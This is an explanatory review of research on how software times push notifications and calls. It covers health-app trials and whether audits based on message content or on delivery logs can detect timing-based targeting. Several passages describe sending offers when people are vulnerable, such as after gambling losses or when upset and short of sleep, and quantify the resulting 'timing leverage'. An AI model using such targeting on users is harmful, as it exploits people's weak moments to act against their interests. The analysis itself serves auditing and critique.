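# Influence by Timing: How AI Systems Can Steer People by Choosing When to Reach Them, and Whether Audits Can Tell

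## What it means to influence someone by timing

Influence by timing is a change in what a person does caused by when a message reaches them, while the message itself stays the same. For example, a food-delivery app might send a customer a push notification (an unrequested message on their phone's screen) offering a discount on dinner. The customer orders if it arrives at 6 PM, when they are hungry and haven't decided what to eat, but swipes it away if it arrives at 6 AM. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a paper on using language models to write such messages, gives nearly the same example of a dinner notification that is wasted at 6 AM, however good its wording.

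Shopkeepers and campaigners have always chosen when to approach people. Software can choose the time separately for each person, many times a day, using phone data about that person's movements and habits, and it can adjust its choices according to what worked. The message doesn't show how its timing was chosen, so a customer who receives a discount can judge whether it is a good one but can't tell why it arrived at that minute.

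That makes timing hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulation by language models, says that persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation is often covert and uses emotional or cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass deliberation. Whether timing is manipulative depends largely on which feature of the moment the sender exploits. A dinner offer sent at dinner time is hardly manipulative, even though the reason for its timing is hidden. A casino that sends an equally truthful offer in the hour after a heavy loss is using the same technique, but it looks much worse.

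### Whether, how much and when

An app that sends messages on its own must decide whether to send any, how many to send, and when. Published work often doesn't separate these choices. A *decision point* is a moment when the system could send a message, whether or not it does. A *timing policy* is the system's rule, fixed or learned from data, for choosing when to send messages.

LinkedIn decides whether to send a less urgent notification separately from when to send it. According to *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), a model first predicts how likely the member is to click, and notifications with poor odds are dropped. The rest wait in a queue until the system picks a moment within a window of a few hours to a few days. In other systems, a single change can affect both decisions. An app that learns to hold its messages during meetings will send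 at different times and probably also send fewer. If its users then open more of what they get, the cause may be the better timing or the smaller number of messages.

The *sending effect* is the change in behaviour that a message causes, compared with sending no message at that moment. The *timing effect* is the change caused by sending the same message at a different moment, without changing the number of messages.

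Most published figures measure the sending effect. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the method behind many of them. In a *micro-randomized trial*, researchers randomize whether each person gets a message at each of hundreds or even thousands of decision points. They then measure a *proximal outcome*, meaning behaviour shortly afterwards, such as steps in the next hour. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of software that adapts its support to a person's current state. All seven micro-randomized trials in its table compare an intervention with its absence, and report results such as 59 extra steps in the half hour after a walking suggestion. Only one entry, a small Dutch trial, has a comparison group that got its reminders at random times,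 and that trial found no significant difference in exercise.

A sending effect can be large while timing makes no difference. If a message's influence does not spill over from one moment to the other, the two effects stand in a simple relation:

timing effect of moving a message from A to B = sending effect at B − sending effect at A

A walking suggestion that adds 60 steps whether it arrives in the morning or the afternoon has a sending effect of 60 and no timing effect. If it adds 20 in the morning and 100 in the afternoon, the average is still 60, but moving the morning message to the afternoon gains 80 steps. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing experimental designs, includes a smoking example in which both effects can be studied. After each short survey about the urge to smoke, the phone randomly shows a prompt half the time, unless the person is driving. Researchers can then test whether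 prompts prevent lapses over the next three hours on average, but to learn about timing they need to ask at what level of urge a prompt helps most.

A more direct approach is to vary when messages arrive. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2021) did this with a chat-based walking coach called Ally+. The study randomly assigned each message to arrive either at a random time or at a time picked by a machine-learning model. The assignment did not affect the message's content. The models improved people's responsiveness by up to 40%, though they could delay a message by only about half an hour.

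Differences in raw outcomes between hours are poor evidence that a message works better at one hour than another. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomized both the time of day and the kind of supportive text message people received, including no message, and asked for a mood rating three hours later. Ratings for the 3 to 6 pm slot were 0.086 points higher on a nine-point scale. The abstract reports that messages were more effective in the afternoon, but the results section attributes this gap to the time window itself, because people reported slightly better moods late in the day whatever they had received. Two of the six kinds of message had a less positive effect on mood in that slot.

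### Why one moment works better than another

Often, good timing simply gets the person to notice the message. *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) reports on a 21-day test in a Yahoo! JAPAN product with more than 680,000 users, in which the system held notifications back until it detected a natural break in what the user was doing. The delay averaged about four minutes, and users responded faster once the notification arrived. These figures don't show whether users responded more often or what they did next. *Not So Timely* (2025), using data from a large Chinese push platform, found that messages arriving one to two minutes after someone turned on the screen drew more engagement than those arriving instantly, and suggests that instant messages feel intrusive.

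A message can also reach someone in a state that changes their response. A hungry person is more receptive to a dinner offer, and a bored person to light entertainment. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people engaged more with entertaining content when a model judged them likely to be bored. An hour earlier, the same person might have noticed the message just as easily, but would have wanted what it offered less or thought harder before accepting.

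A message can have more influence when it arrives shortly before a decision, whatever the person's mood. A reminder to compare energy tariffs is useful in the week before a contract renews but nearly useless the week after. Likewise, the smoking prompt can only help if it arrives before the cigarette.

Timing also includes how long it has been since the sender last made contact. *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research* (2015) describes a two-week study of 20 people in which feelings about an interruption depended on how many interruptions they had recently had. Qian and colleagues warn of habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal and may eventually stop noticing it. Spacing is the aspect of timing that is hardest to separate from the amount of contact, because moving one message also changes the gap before the next. Regularity may have its own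 effect, and a registered trial, *Competing Behavioral Mechanisms for Notification Timing in a Digital Health Experiment*, aims to isolate it by testing whether consistent or variable timing is better at keeping people using a health app.

In practice, these causes mix. At six in the evening, a customer may be looking at the phone, hungry and about to order. How much each cause contributes matters when judging the sender, because waiting until people pick up their phones is different from waiting until they are exhausted, even if both gain a company the same number of responses.

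### Vulnerability, opportunity and receptivity

Health researchers have established terms for such moments because they build software meant to help people at the right time. A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a programme of support, usually on a phone, that uses frequent information about a person to decide what to offer and when. Qian and colleagues contrast its "push" messages with "pull" material that people look up for themselves. Pull material works only if someone recognises that they need help and looks for it. Push messages require neither, which is their advantage in health care and also why they can influence people who were not looking for anything.

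Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues proposed the framework, which has six parts. HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, illustrates them. The distal outcome is the long-term aim, in this case lasting physical activity. The proximal outcome is the short-term change that should lead to it, such as steps taken soon after a suggestion. At each decision point, the app chooses among intervention options: suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, suggesting a minute or two of movement, or sending nothing. Tailoring variables are the facts about the person that guide this choice, and a decision rule links those facts to the options. In these terms, a timing policy is the part of the decision rule that determines when the app sends a suggestion.

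*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* sets out three states that a rule for timing messages should look for. A person in a state of vulnerability is susceptible to a bad health outcome, while a person in a state of opportunity is susceptible to a change for the better. Receptivity is a person's ability and willingness at a given moment to take in support and act on it. A driver under heavy stress is vulnerable but not receptive, and sending them a message could be dangerous.

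Vulnerability and receptivity can occur at different times in less dramatic cases too. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* suggests that a prompt to seek company may suit a receptive moment, while a breathing exercise may help more during acute distress. If that is right, the best moment to reach a person depends on the kind of message. Receptivity has also received less attention than vulnerability. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* found that most of the measurements in the apps it examined could have been used to detect vulnerability but not receptivity.

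Outside health care, *vulnerable state* needs a slightly broader definition, because a seller is not trying to prevent a bad outcome. Here it means a period in which a person is unusually likely to act against their own interest. Detecting such a state is much the same problem in either setting. A measurement that lets a support service reach a gambler when the urge to gamble is strong would presumably work just as well for a betting company, and none of the framework's six parts rules out that use.

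### How much timing can achieve

Suppose, as an invented example, that all customers of a shopping app behave alike. At 20% of decision points, a customer is in a vulnerable state, say upset and short of sleep, and buys after 10% of the offers sent then. At all other decision points, the customer buys after 2% of offers. Customers can buy the item only through an offer. The app has 5,000 decision points and sends 1,000 identical offers, either regardless of state (the blind mailing) or mostly in the vulnerable state (the timed mailing).

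| State | Blind mailing: offers | Blind mailing: purchases | Timed mailing: offers | Timed mailing: purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (10% buy) | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Other (2% buy) | 800 | 16 | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 1,000 | 84 |

*Timing leverage* is the number of responses a sender gets by choosing when to send messages, divided by the number the same messages would get if sent without regard to the recipients' state. Here it is 84 / 36, or about 2.3. A seller who didn't choose moments would have to send roughly 2,330 offers to get 84 purchases.

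Leverage has a ceiling. The overall response rate of any mailing is an average of the rates in the different states, weighted by how many offers go to each, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. With content and number fixed, the best the seller can do is to send every offer in the state with the highest rate:

maximum leverage = response rate in the best state / average response rate = 10 / 3.6 ≈ 2.8

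Timing can influence people only if their responses vary with their state. If customers bought after 3.6% of offers in every state, the ceiling would be 1, and the thousand offers would bring 36 purchases no matter when the offers arrived.

The app can reach the ceiling only if there are enough vulnerable moments for all its offers. If people are vulnerable at 1% of decision points instead of 20%, the average rate drops to 2.08%, which raises the ceiling to about 4.8. But 5,000 decision points then include only 50 vulnerable ones. Even if the app uses all 50, its thousand offers bring 24 purchases, compared with 20.8 for a blind mailing, so its leverage is only about 1.2. Detection errors also lower leverage. In the original example, if half the moments the app identifies as vulnerable are ordinary, the offers it sends at the moments it identifies sell at an average rate of 6%, and leverage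 cannot exceed 1.7.

The calculations also assume that the 10% rate stays the same when the app concentrates its offers on bad nights, but habituation might well lower it. The assumption that nobody buys without an offer matters even more. Suppose customers could buy the item at any time and tended to do so when upset, whether or not they had received an offer. The timed mailing would still precede more purchases than the blind one, so its leverage would look large, even though changing when the offers went out might have had no effect on purchases.

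### What a reader of the messages would see

An audit checks a system against a standard, such as a law or a company's own policy, and is usually done by someone who did not build the system. A *content audit* judges the system by the messages it produced. A content audit of the two mailings would find no difference between them, because each consists of a thousand copies of the same truthful offer. The sales figures differ, but an auditor would find 84 purchases odd only if they knew that a blind mailing would have brought 36.

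A *timing audit* tests whether the moments of delivery depend on the person's state, and with what effect. This requires a *delivery log*, which records every decision point, including those when the app sent nothing. The log must also include the customer's state at each point. Records of the thousand offers alone would not be enough, even if they included the customer's state. An auditor who learned that 800 of the offers went to people in a vulnerable state could not call this targeting without knowing how often those people were in that state anyway. With the full log, the auditor can tell the two mailings apart. In the blind mailing, offers went out at 20% of vulnerable decision points and 20% of the others. In the timed mailing, the figures are 80% and 5%, a gap that chance would practically never produce over 5,000 decision points.

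## Health-app trials that randomize each notification

The best experimental evidence on what a single phone message does comes from micro-randomized trials of health apps. Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed the design because theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to guide rules about exactly when to deliver support. Studying timing was therefore part of the design's original purpose, but researchers have mostly used it to measure the effect of sending a message compared with not sending one.

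### How the design works

Qian and colleagues explain the design using HeartSteps, the walking app introduced above, with data from 37 inactive adults over 42 days.

The researchers originally planned a decision point for every minute of the waking day. But earlier data on employed people showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, which suggested that a message had the most room to change behaviour then. They settled on those five times, and each participant chose the exact hours. Each person therefore had 210 decision points, all at times that had already been judged good for sending a message.

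At each decision point, the app checked whether the person was available. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that they were driving, if they were walking or had just stopped, or if they had turned suggestions off for a few hours. The app didn't randomize when someone was unavailable, so the trial can't show how a message would have affected them at those times.

If the person was available, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 60%. Half of the suggestions were for a short walk and half were for a minute or two of movement, such as stretching. The app sent about three suggestions a day because the researchers wanted people to see two, and they had learned in pilot tests that roughly one a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket. They therefore estimated the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not the person saw it.

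The proximal outcome was the number of steps a wristband counted in the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought 15 minutes might be too short for people to act on a suggestion. Over an hour, ordinary walking might have masked the effect of a brief bout of movement.

Statisticians call the quantity they estimate from such data the *causal excursion effect*. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines it as the expected difference in the proximal outcome between delivering and withholding a message, given that the person is available and given their recent history. For decision point t and context s:

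effect(t, s) = E[ Y(sent at t) − Y(not sent at t) | available at t, context = s ]

In HeartSteps, Y is the number of steps in the next half hour. E is an average over everyone who is available in that context, whatever messages they got before. The context can be anything the app recorded before its random choice, such as the person's location or days in the study. If researchers leave out the context, they get one average effect for each decision point, and can average those over the whole trial.

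The word "excursion" refers to a brief departure from the trial's usual schedule of messages. People follow the schedule up to time t, and then the app either sends a message or doesn't. The effect of sending therefore depends on the schedule, and even a clear result holds only for the amount of contact in that trial. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule of one message every other day with a schedule of four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, in which case one more message would do almost nothing.

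Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message at the same moment, so researchers compare many moments. In the simplest case, they take the average outcome after decision points with a message and subtract the average after those without. They can usually get a more precise estimate by also predicting each outcome from what came before it, such as steps in the previous half hour. The method that Qian and colleagues describe, weighted and centered least squares, fits this equation:

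outcome = prediction from history + effect × (A − p) + error

A is 1 if the app sent a message and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability of sending. HeartSteps sends a message 60% of the time, so A − p is 0.4 when it sends one and −0.6 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. Because sending is random, the average is zero for every possible history, so a poor prediction of how far someone will walk makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. This is useful because nobody can write down a correct model of how far someone will walk after hundreds of earlier messages and measurements.

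A HeartSteps suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by about 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 1% decrease to a 31% increase. Walking suggestions accounted for most of the gain, and suggestions to stretch or move about had no detectable effect. People who walked after a suggestion may also have walked less later in the day, which a half-hour step count would miss.

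The average doesn't show how steeply the effect declined. Qian and colleagues estimated that a suggestion raised steps by 66% on the first day but by only 16% midway through the study. Their model assumes that the effect (on a logarithmic scale) falls by the same amount each day, which means it reaches zero after about four weeks. With 37 people, it is hard to know whether the suggestions stopped working then or the model's straight-line decline is too simple. *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity* reports a similar pattern, in which texts added 729 steps a day at first and then had less and less effect.

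The HeartSteps team responded with a second trial, in which an algorithm lowered the chance of a suggestion when a person seemed to be responding less. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a year-long version that also uses a learning algorithm to randomize walking suggestions. Lowering the chance of a suggestion is a sensible way to avoid wearing people out, but it can change the number of messages as well as their timing.

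### Getting people to open an app

Step counts are hard to change, and many apps send notifications with the more modest aim of getting people to come back. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) analysed data over 89 days from 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial workplace well-being app used mainly by office workers.

The JOOL app picked one of six times of day at random, from 8:30 am to 8:30 pm, and then sent a health tip at that time with 50% probability. The outcome was whether the user rated their sleep, energy and so on in the app within the next 24 hours. Anyone who opens the app has to complete these ratings first, so the outcome is close to a measure of whether people opened it.

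Sending a tip made users 3.9% more likely to complete the ratings (95% interval 1% to 8%). This increase is relative, so if 50% of users would have completed the ratings anyway, about 52% would after a tip. The researchers found no sign that the effect changed over the roughly 12-week trial.

These results come from a fairly willing group. The researchers excluded the 62% of the 3,300 people with the app who had notifications turned off. JOOL also left inactive users alone for longer, waiting 15 days between decisions for anyone who hadn't opened the app in a month. That may have helped prevent the kind of decline seen in HeartSteps, but the two trials differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

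Drink Less, a free British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, got a much bigger response. It originally sent a reminder at 11 am to fill in a diary of drinks and mood. *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020) found that users were about four times as likely to open the app in the hour after the reminder as in the hour before. That comparison can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effects of anything else that changes between 10 am and noon. The same data showed that people naturally used the app more in the evening.

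In *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App* (2020), Bell, Garnett and colleagues describe moving the app's reminder to 8 pm for a randomized trial. They chose the evening because people might be more vulnerable to heavy drinking then and also have more opportunity to use the app.

*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 349 users. Each evening for 30 days, the app randomly sent each user the standard reminder, a newly written message or nothing. Users opened the app between 8 and 9 pm on about 13% of evenings with a message and 3.6% of evenings without one. After adjustment for other factors, a message made opening the app 3.5 times as likely. The wording made little difference.

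Users opened the app within 24 hours about 35% of the time after a message and 28% of the time without one. That is a gain of about seven percentage points over the day, compared with about nine in the first hour. If these raw figures are right, roughly a quarter of the extra openings in the first hour would have happened later anyway. The choice of outcome window can therefore change how effective the same notification looks.

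The messages didn't clearly keep people using the app either. The researchers also randomly assigned some people to a daily 11 am reminder and others to no notifications. The median user in the no-notification group stopped using the app after 7 days, compared with 11 days in each of the other groups, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The researchers recruited under a third of the 2,000 people they wanted, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The diary entries were too patchy and unreliable to show whether anyone drank less.

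### When people open the app but don't change

The myBPmyLife trial measured both app use and health behaviour in people with high blood pressure. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,517 decision points from 287 people over six months. Participants chose four times of day, and at each one the app had a 25% chance of sending a message encouraging either physical activity or a lower-salt food choice.

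| Message | Outcome | With message / without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Steps in the next hour | 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
| Diet | Lower-salt choices logged in the next 24 hours | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) |
| Diet | App use in the next hour | 1.96 (1.81 to 2.10) |

People took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so a 1% increase is about five steps. The interval makes an average effect as large as HeartSteps' 14% very unlikely for this group. The diet messages nearly doubled app use and more than doubled searches for low-salt foods. The researchers did not decide to analyze app use until after the trial, so that result calls for some caution, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

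The simplest explanation is that opening an app takes a tap, while changing a meal takes planning, shopping and sometimes persuading the rest of the family. Most people who open the app may never get as far as changing a meal. Suppose a message raises app use from 5% to 10% of occasions, and one in ten of the extra visits leads to a healthier meal. App use has doubled, but only one message in 200 has changed what someone eats. A trial could easily detect the increase in app use and miss the change in eating.

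Participants may also have had little room to improve, since they already averaged about 7,400 steps a day. In an exploratory analysis, activity messages did raise steps among those who were less active at the start, though only by 4%.

Alternatively, the messages may have worked in ways the researchers didn't measure. Someone might go for a walk two hours later, or learn which soups are salty and buy a different one the following week. Golbus and colleagues also point out that people may have made lower-salt choices without logging them. But the messages were bringing people into the app, where they could log their choices, so one might have expected at least some increase in logged lower-salt choices.

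The full programme did change behaviour. After six months, people who had the app and its messages as well as a blood-pressure monitor and a smartwatch walked 489 more steps a day and ate 285 mg less sodium than people who had only the two devices. Their blood pressure fell no further than the comparison group's. Golbus and colleagues suggest that using the app, with its goals and feedback, may have produced these gains. If so, the notifications could have helped indirectly by bringing people back to the app. The trial can't confirm this because it didn't compare the app with and without notifications over six months.

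Recent reviews don't establish how much individual messages contribute. *Mobile Phone Messaging–Based Interventions to Improve Physical Activity in Patients With Cancer* (2025) combined five studies that measured activity with devices and found a small to moderate improvement of 0.37 standard deviations. Across nine studies that relied on self-reports, the improvement was 0.20 and not statistically significant. Both figures include the effects of everything the messaging programmes offered, so they can't be compared with the effect of one notification on the next hour.

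Research on programmes that adapt to a person's state is at an earlier stage. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* (2026) found 14 studies in people with chronic diseases, all pilot or feasibility studies with 8 to 108 participants. There seems to be no pooled estimate across micro-randomized trials, and one would be hard to interpret because the trials measure outcomes as different as steps in half an hour and app use over a day.

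### Which comparisons test timing

The main result of each of these trials is a sending effect. JOOL offers the most material for comparing that effect between moments.

At weekends, a JOOL tip made people 8.7% more likely to complete their ratings, compared with 2.5% on weekdays. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (P = .18), even though the weekend result was significant on its own and the weekday result was not. On Bidargaddi and colleagues' figures, the boost from a tip was about 6 percentage points larger at weekends, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points smaller to 16 points larger, so moving tips to the weekend might help noticeably or not at all.

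The largest estimate for any time of day was an 11.8% increase at 12:30 pm on weekends. The paper's abstract gives a 90% interval of 2% to 13% for this figure, but the results section gives 2% to 23%. The abstract is almost certainly wrong, because the results section gives 2% to 13% as the interval for 12:30 pm on weekdays, where the estimate was 7.4%.

Even with the right interval, this is weak evidence that weekend lunchtimes are a better time to send notifications. The researchers looked at six times on weekdays and five at weekends, and the largest of eleven noisy estimates will usually be too high. They treated this analysis as exploratory and ran no significance tests on it. They still wrote in their abstract that the results suggest people are more likely to engage when notifications arrive at midday on weekends.

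JOOL's design could have supported a better test because the app picked the time of day at random. The people considered for a tip at lunchtime should have been much like those considered in the evening, so formally comparing the two groups would have come close to measuring a timing effect. But JOOL matched its tips to the user's situation, including the time of day, so the lunchtime and evening tips weren't necessarily the same. The researchers would have needed to hold the tips constant or compare only times at which the same tips were equally likely. *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* (2026) describes another trial with random times, in which parents get seven prompts a day, but the planned comparison is between an intervention and a control at each prompt.

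In HeartSteps, walking suggestions had a larger effect when people were at home or at work than when they were elsewhere, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and only just reached significance (p = .049). The app also had no control over where people were, so those who were out at a decision point may have been different people from those at home, or busy with different things. An app could still use the pattern to decide when to send suggestions, but the trial can't show that delaying a particular person's suggestion until they get home would make them walk more.

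The Drink Less trial can't show whether 8 pm was a good time to send messages, because every message it randomized went out at 8 pm. Comparing the evening group with the group that got a daily 11 am reminder doesn't help much, because the number and wording of the messages also differed. Bell and colleagues say they didn't compare times of day to avoid burdening users with too many notifications.

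Golbus and colleagues randomized messages at four times of day but didn't test whether the effect varied between them, so their null result for steps doesn't rule out a timing effect. If activity messages added 4% to step counts at lunch and nothing at the other three times, the average would be the 1% they found. Their data are public, so someone could check, but each time of day has only a quarter of the decision points. The interval around each estimate would be about twice as wide as the overall one, roughly plus or minus six percentage points, so a 4% effect at lunch could easily go undetected.

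## Trials that compare a chosen moment with a random or fixed one

Few trials have measured a timing effect directly. The most informative is probably one in which 83 people with iPhones used Ally+, the walking coach mentioned earlier, for three weeks in late 2019.

### How Ally+ chose its moments

The coach opened each conversation with just a greeting, such as "Good morning" and the person's name. Only after the person answered did it send the coaching message, which was a step goal in the morning, sometimes a progress report during the day, and the result at night. Mishra and colleagues counted how often people answered within ten minutes. They told participants that the study was about how surroundings affect physical activity, and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

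For each greeting, a server signalled the phone at a random time within a part of the day. The app then randomly chose one of three delivery methods. Under the random method, it sent the greeting at once. Under the other two, a machine-learning model first predicted whether the person would answer within ten minutes. If it predicted an answer, the app sent the greeting, and if not, the app tried again every five minutes for half an hour.

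The models used a short list of inputs:

- whether it was a weekday or weekend, and morning, afternoon or evening
- the battery level and whether the phone was charging
- whether the phone was locked, and how long ago that had last changed
- whether the phone was on Wi-Fi
- whether the person was still, on foot, running, cycling or in a vehicle

Most of these are clues to whether someone is holding the phone and free to respond. None measures mood or stress directly, so Ally+ tested whether software can find moments when people will notice and answer a message, not moments when they are vulnerable.

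The researchers trained one model on data from 141 iPhone users of an earlier version of the coach and never changed it. The other model, which the app began using on day eight, kept learning. It averaged a prediction based on the earlier users with one based on the participant's own replies so far.

People answered 28.4% of greetings within ten minutes when the greetings were sent at random times, and 39.2% when the fixed model chose the time. That is a gain of 10.8 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 16), or a relative increase of 38%. The learning model's gain over random timing was 4.4 points, a relative increase of 15%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

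A software fault also kept the app from using the learning model for the first two or three weeks of data collection. Some participants had finished before the researchers released a fix, and others didn't install it. As a result, the learning model timed only 241 of the study's 2,023 greetings, and only 61 people received any of them. People who install an update when asked are probably keener than average, which would make the learning model look more effective than it was. When the researchers compared greetings within those 61 people, its advantage fell from 15% to about 10%, while the fixed model's stayed at 37%.

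Over the three weeks, prompt replies to randomly timed greetings fell significantly, while those under the fixed model barely declined. Under the learning model, they rose by almost one percentage point a day and overtook the fixed model's after day 19, but with so few greetings this rise could also be due to chance (p = 0.29). Good timing may therefore have slowed habituation. But the share of greetings that people answered at any time fell under both the fixed model and the random method, so the fixed model didn't stop people from drifting away.

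### What happened when no good moment came

A system that drops a message whenever it can't find a good moment will have a high reply rate even if choosing moments has no effect. Ally+ avoided this problem by sending every greeting. If half an hour passed without a suitable moment, it sent the greeting in the 31st minute. However, it recorded these greetings as randomly timed.

Mishra and colleagues defend this by saying that 31 minutes after a random time is still a random time. That isn't quite right, because a moment that follows half an hour in which the model rejected every moment is likely to be worse than average. Suppose people answer 40% of greetings at good moments and 20% at bad ones, half of all moments are good, and bad moments always last longer than half an hour. Waiting then achieves nothing, and both methods have a true response rate of 30%. But the model's recorded rate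 is 40%, because it includes only the greetings sent at good moments. The greetings sent after the model found no good moment are counted in the random group, which lowers that group's rate to 27%. The records would show a 50% gain even though the model made no difference.

The counts suggest that Ally+ had many leftover greetings. The app was equally likely to pick the random method and the fixed model, yet it recorded 1,091 greetings under the random method and only 691 under the fixed model. The software fault may explain part of this difference. If the fixed model's leftovers account for all of it, the app originally assigned about 891 greetings to each method, and 200 of the fixed model's ended up in the wrong group. The table shows how moving those 200 back would change the result, depending on how often people promptly answered them, which Mishra and colleagues don't report.

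| Leftovers answered promptly (assumed) | Fixed model, corrected | Random time, corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 37% | 28% | 8 points |
| 20% | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| 10% | 33% | 33% | none |

The fixed model predicted only modestly well on the earlier data, so the moments it rejected were probably not as bad as assumed in the last row. There is probably still some gain, but 38% is likely too high. The trial measured replies to a greeting, and Mishra and colleagues don't report whether people walked more after well-timed greetings.

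### Why Healthy Mind found no difference

An earlier British trial seems to contradict Ally+. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* (Morrison, Hargood and colleagues, 2017) tested Healthy Mind, an Android app with breathing exercises and other stress-management tools. One group got notifications when a model predicted, from location, movement and time of day, that they would respond. A second group got one notification a day at a random time between 5 and 8 pm, and a third got one every three days in the same window.

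The researchers reported no meaningful difference between the sensor-timed and daily notifications. The average person in the sensor-timed group acted on 25% of notifications, compared with 19% in the daily group, a relative gain of about a third and close to the main result of Ally+. But the trial was too small to tell whether the gain was real, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 23 points better. A technical error had spoiled the data of 85 of the 162 people who joined, leaving 25 in the sensor-timed group, 19 in the daily group and 33 in the group with fewer notifications.

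The fixed time was also hard to beat, because Morrison and colleagues had chosen 5 to 8 pm based on earlier research suggesting that people use such apps outside working hours. Their trial therefore tested whether using sensors to choose the time works better than a sensible guess, while Ally+ tested whether using a model works better than picking a random time in the same part of the day.

Mishra and colleagues explain the null result differently. They argue that Healthy Mind built a separate model for each person from too little data, and that its inputs were poor predictors of whether someone would respond. The first argument is convincing, because the app's learning period lasted about two notifications and people in the sensor-timed group received only eight on average in two weeks. The second is weaker, because Ally+ also used movement and time of day. Mishra and colleagues left out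 location partly because their earlier study found no link between location and replies among iPhone users, but they cite other studies in which it mattered.

Interviews with six Healthy Mind users suggest another reason why timing might have mattered little. Most said they viewed notifications when it suited them, rather than when the app sent them. Across all three groups, people took almost three hours on average to view a notification, by which time whatever the sensors had detected was probably out of date.

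### A larger test with phone calls

A trial in India had far more people and a cleaner comparison. Kilkari, a government programme, makes weekly recorded calls about health to pregnant women and new mothers, and normally picks the time at random. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) compared random call times with learned ones for about 12,900 mothers. Both groups had the same kind of recorded calls and the same schedule of up to nine attempts.

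The software had only three weeks of calls from which to learn which of seven two-hour slots suited each mother, so it pooled information across mothers. In effect, it worked from a table with a row for each mother and a column for each slot, where each cell held her chance of answering at that time. Most cells were blank or rested on one or two calls. The algorithm assumed that a few common patterns, such as being free only in the evening, explained most of the table, and it filled the gaps using mothers with similar records.

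Over the next two weeks, mothers answered 46.3% of call attempts at learned times and 44.8% at random times. The 1.5-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the groups already differed by 0.5 points before the software started choosing times, so the real gain may be nearer one point. The analysis also leaves out mothers who dropped out of the programme during the trial. Without adjusting for either problem, the timing leverage is 46.3 / 44.8, or about 1.03, compared with at most 1.38 for Ally+.

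Part of the reason is that timing could make little difference for many mothers. About 40% in each group answered every attempt, and 7% answered none. After the researchers excluded the same share of each group at both extremes, the learned times did better among the rest, with 37.6% answered against 35.6%.

Dasgupta and colleagues also estimated that if the software had called each mother in the slot where she had answered most often so far, mothers would have answered 43.6% of calls, slightly fewer than when called at random. This supports the idea that Healthy Mind had too little data on each person, because whether someone answers a few calls depends more on luck than on habit.

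### Asking people when they need a message

Instead of inferring a good moment from a phone's sensors, an app can ask. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, 25 people who were seeking psychotherapy answered six short surveys a day. After each survey, the app picked one of four rules by chance to decide whether to encourage them to contact someone for support:

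- **Fixed cutoff:** send a message if the person rated their negative emotions, stress, loneliness or rumination at 5 or more out of 7.
- **Personal threshold:** send one if any of these ratings was unusually high for that person.
- **Stated need:** send one if the person said it would help to talk to someone right now.
- **No message:** send nothing, whatever the answers.

People said they had followed the advice after 43% of messages sent under the stated-need rule, compared with 22% under the personal threshold and 23% under the fixed cutoff. They also rated the stated-need messages as better timed.

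Someone who has just said that it would help to talk may be about to call a friend anyway, and may then credit the app for the call. The 43% therefore doesn't show that the stated-need rule made the messages twice as effective. To separate the effect of the message from the choice of moment, researchers need to know what people do at moments of similar need when no message arrives. The app didn't collect that information, because it asked whether people had followed its advice only after it had given some.

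The no-message rule does allow a comparison on a different outcome, a seven-point rating at the next survey of whether people had sought support. At moments that met at least one of the rules, the average was 3.20 after a message and 2.72 without one (P = .04). The difference wasn't significant for any single rule. The paper appears to have swapped the labels for stated need and fixed cutoff here, because the averages for the separate rules combine to give 3.20 only if those labels are reversed. With the labels corrected, a message at a moment of stated need raised the average from 2.82 to 3.50, the largest of the three gains, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size (P = .27).

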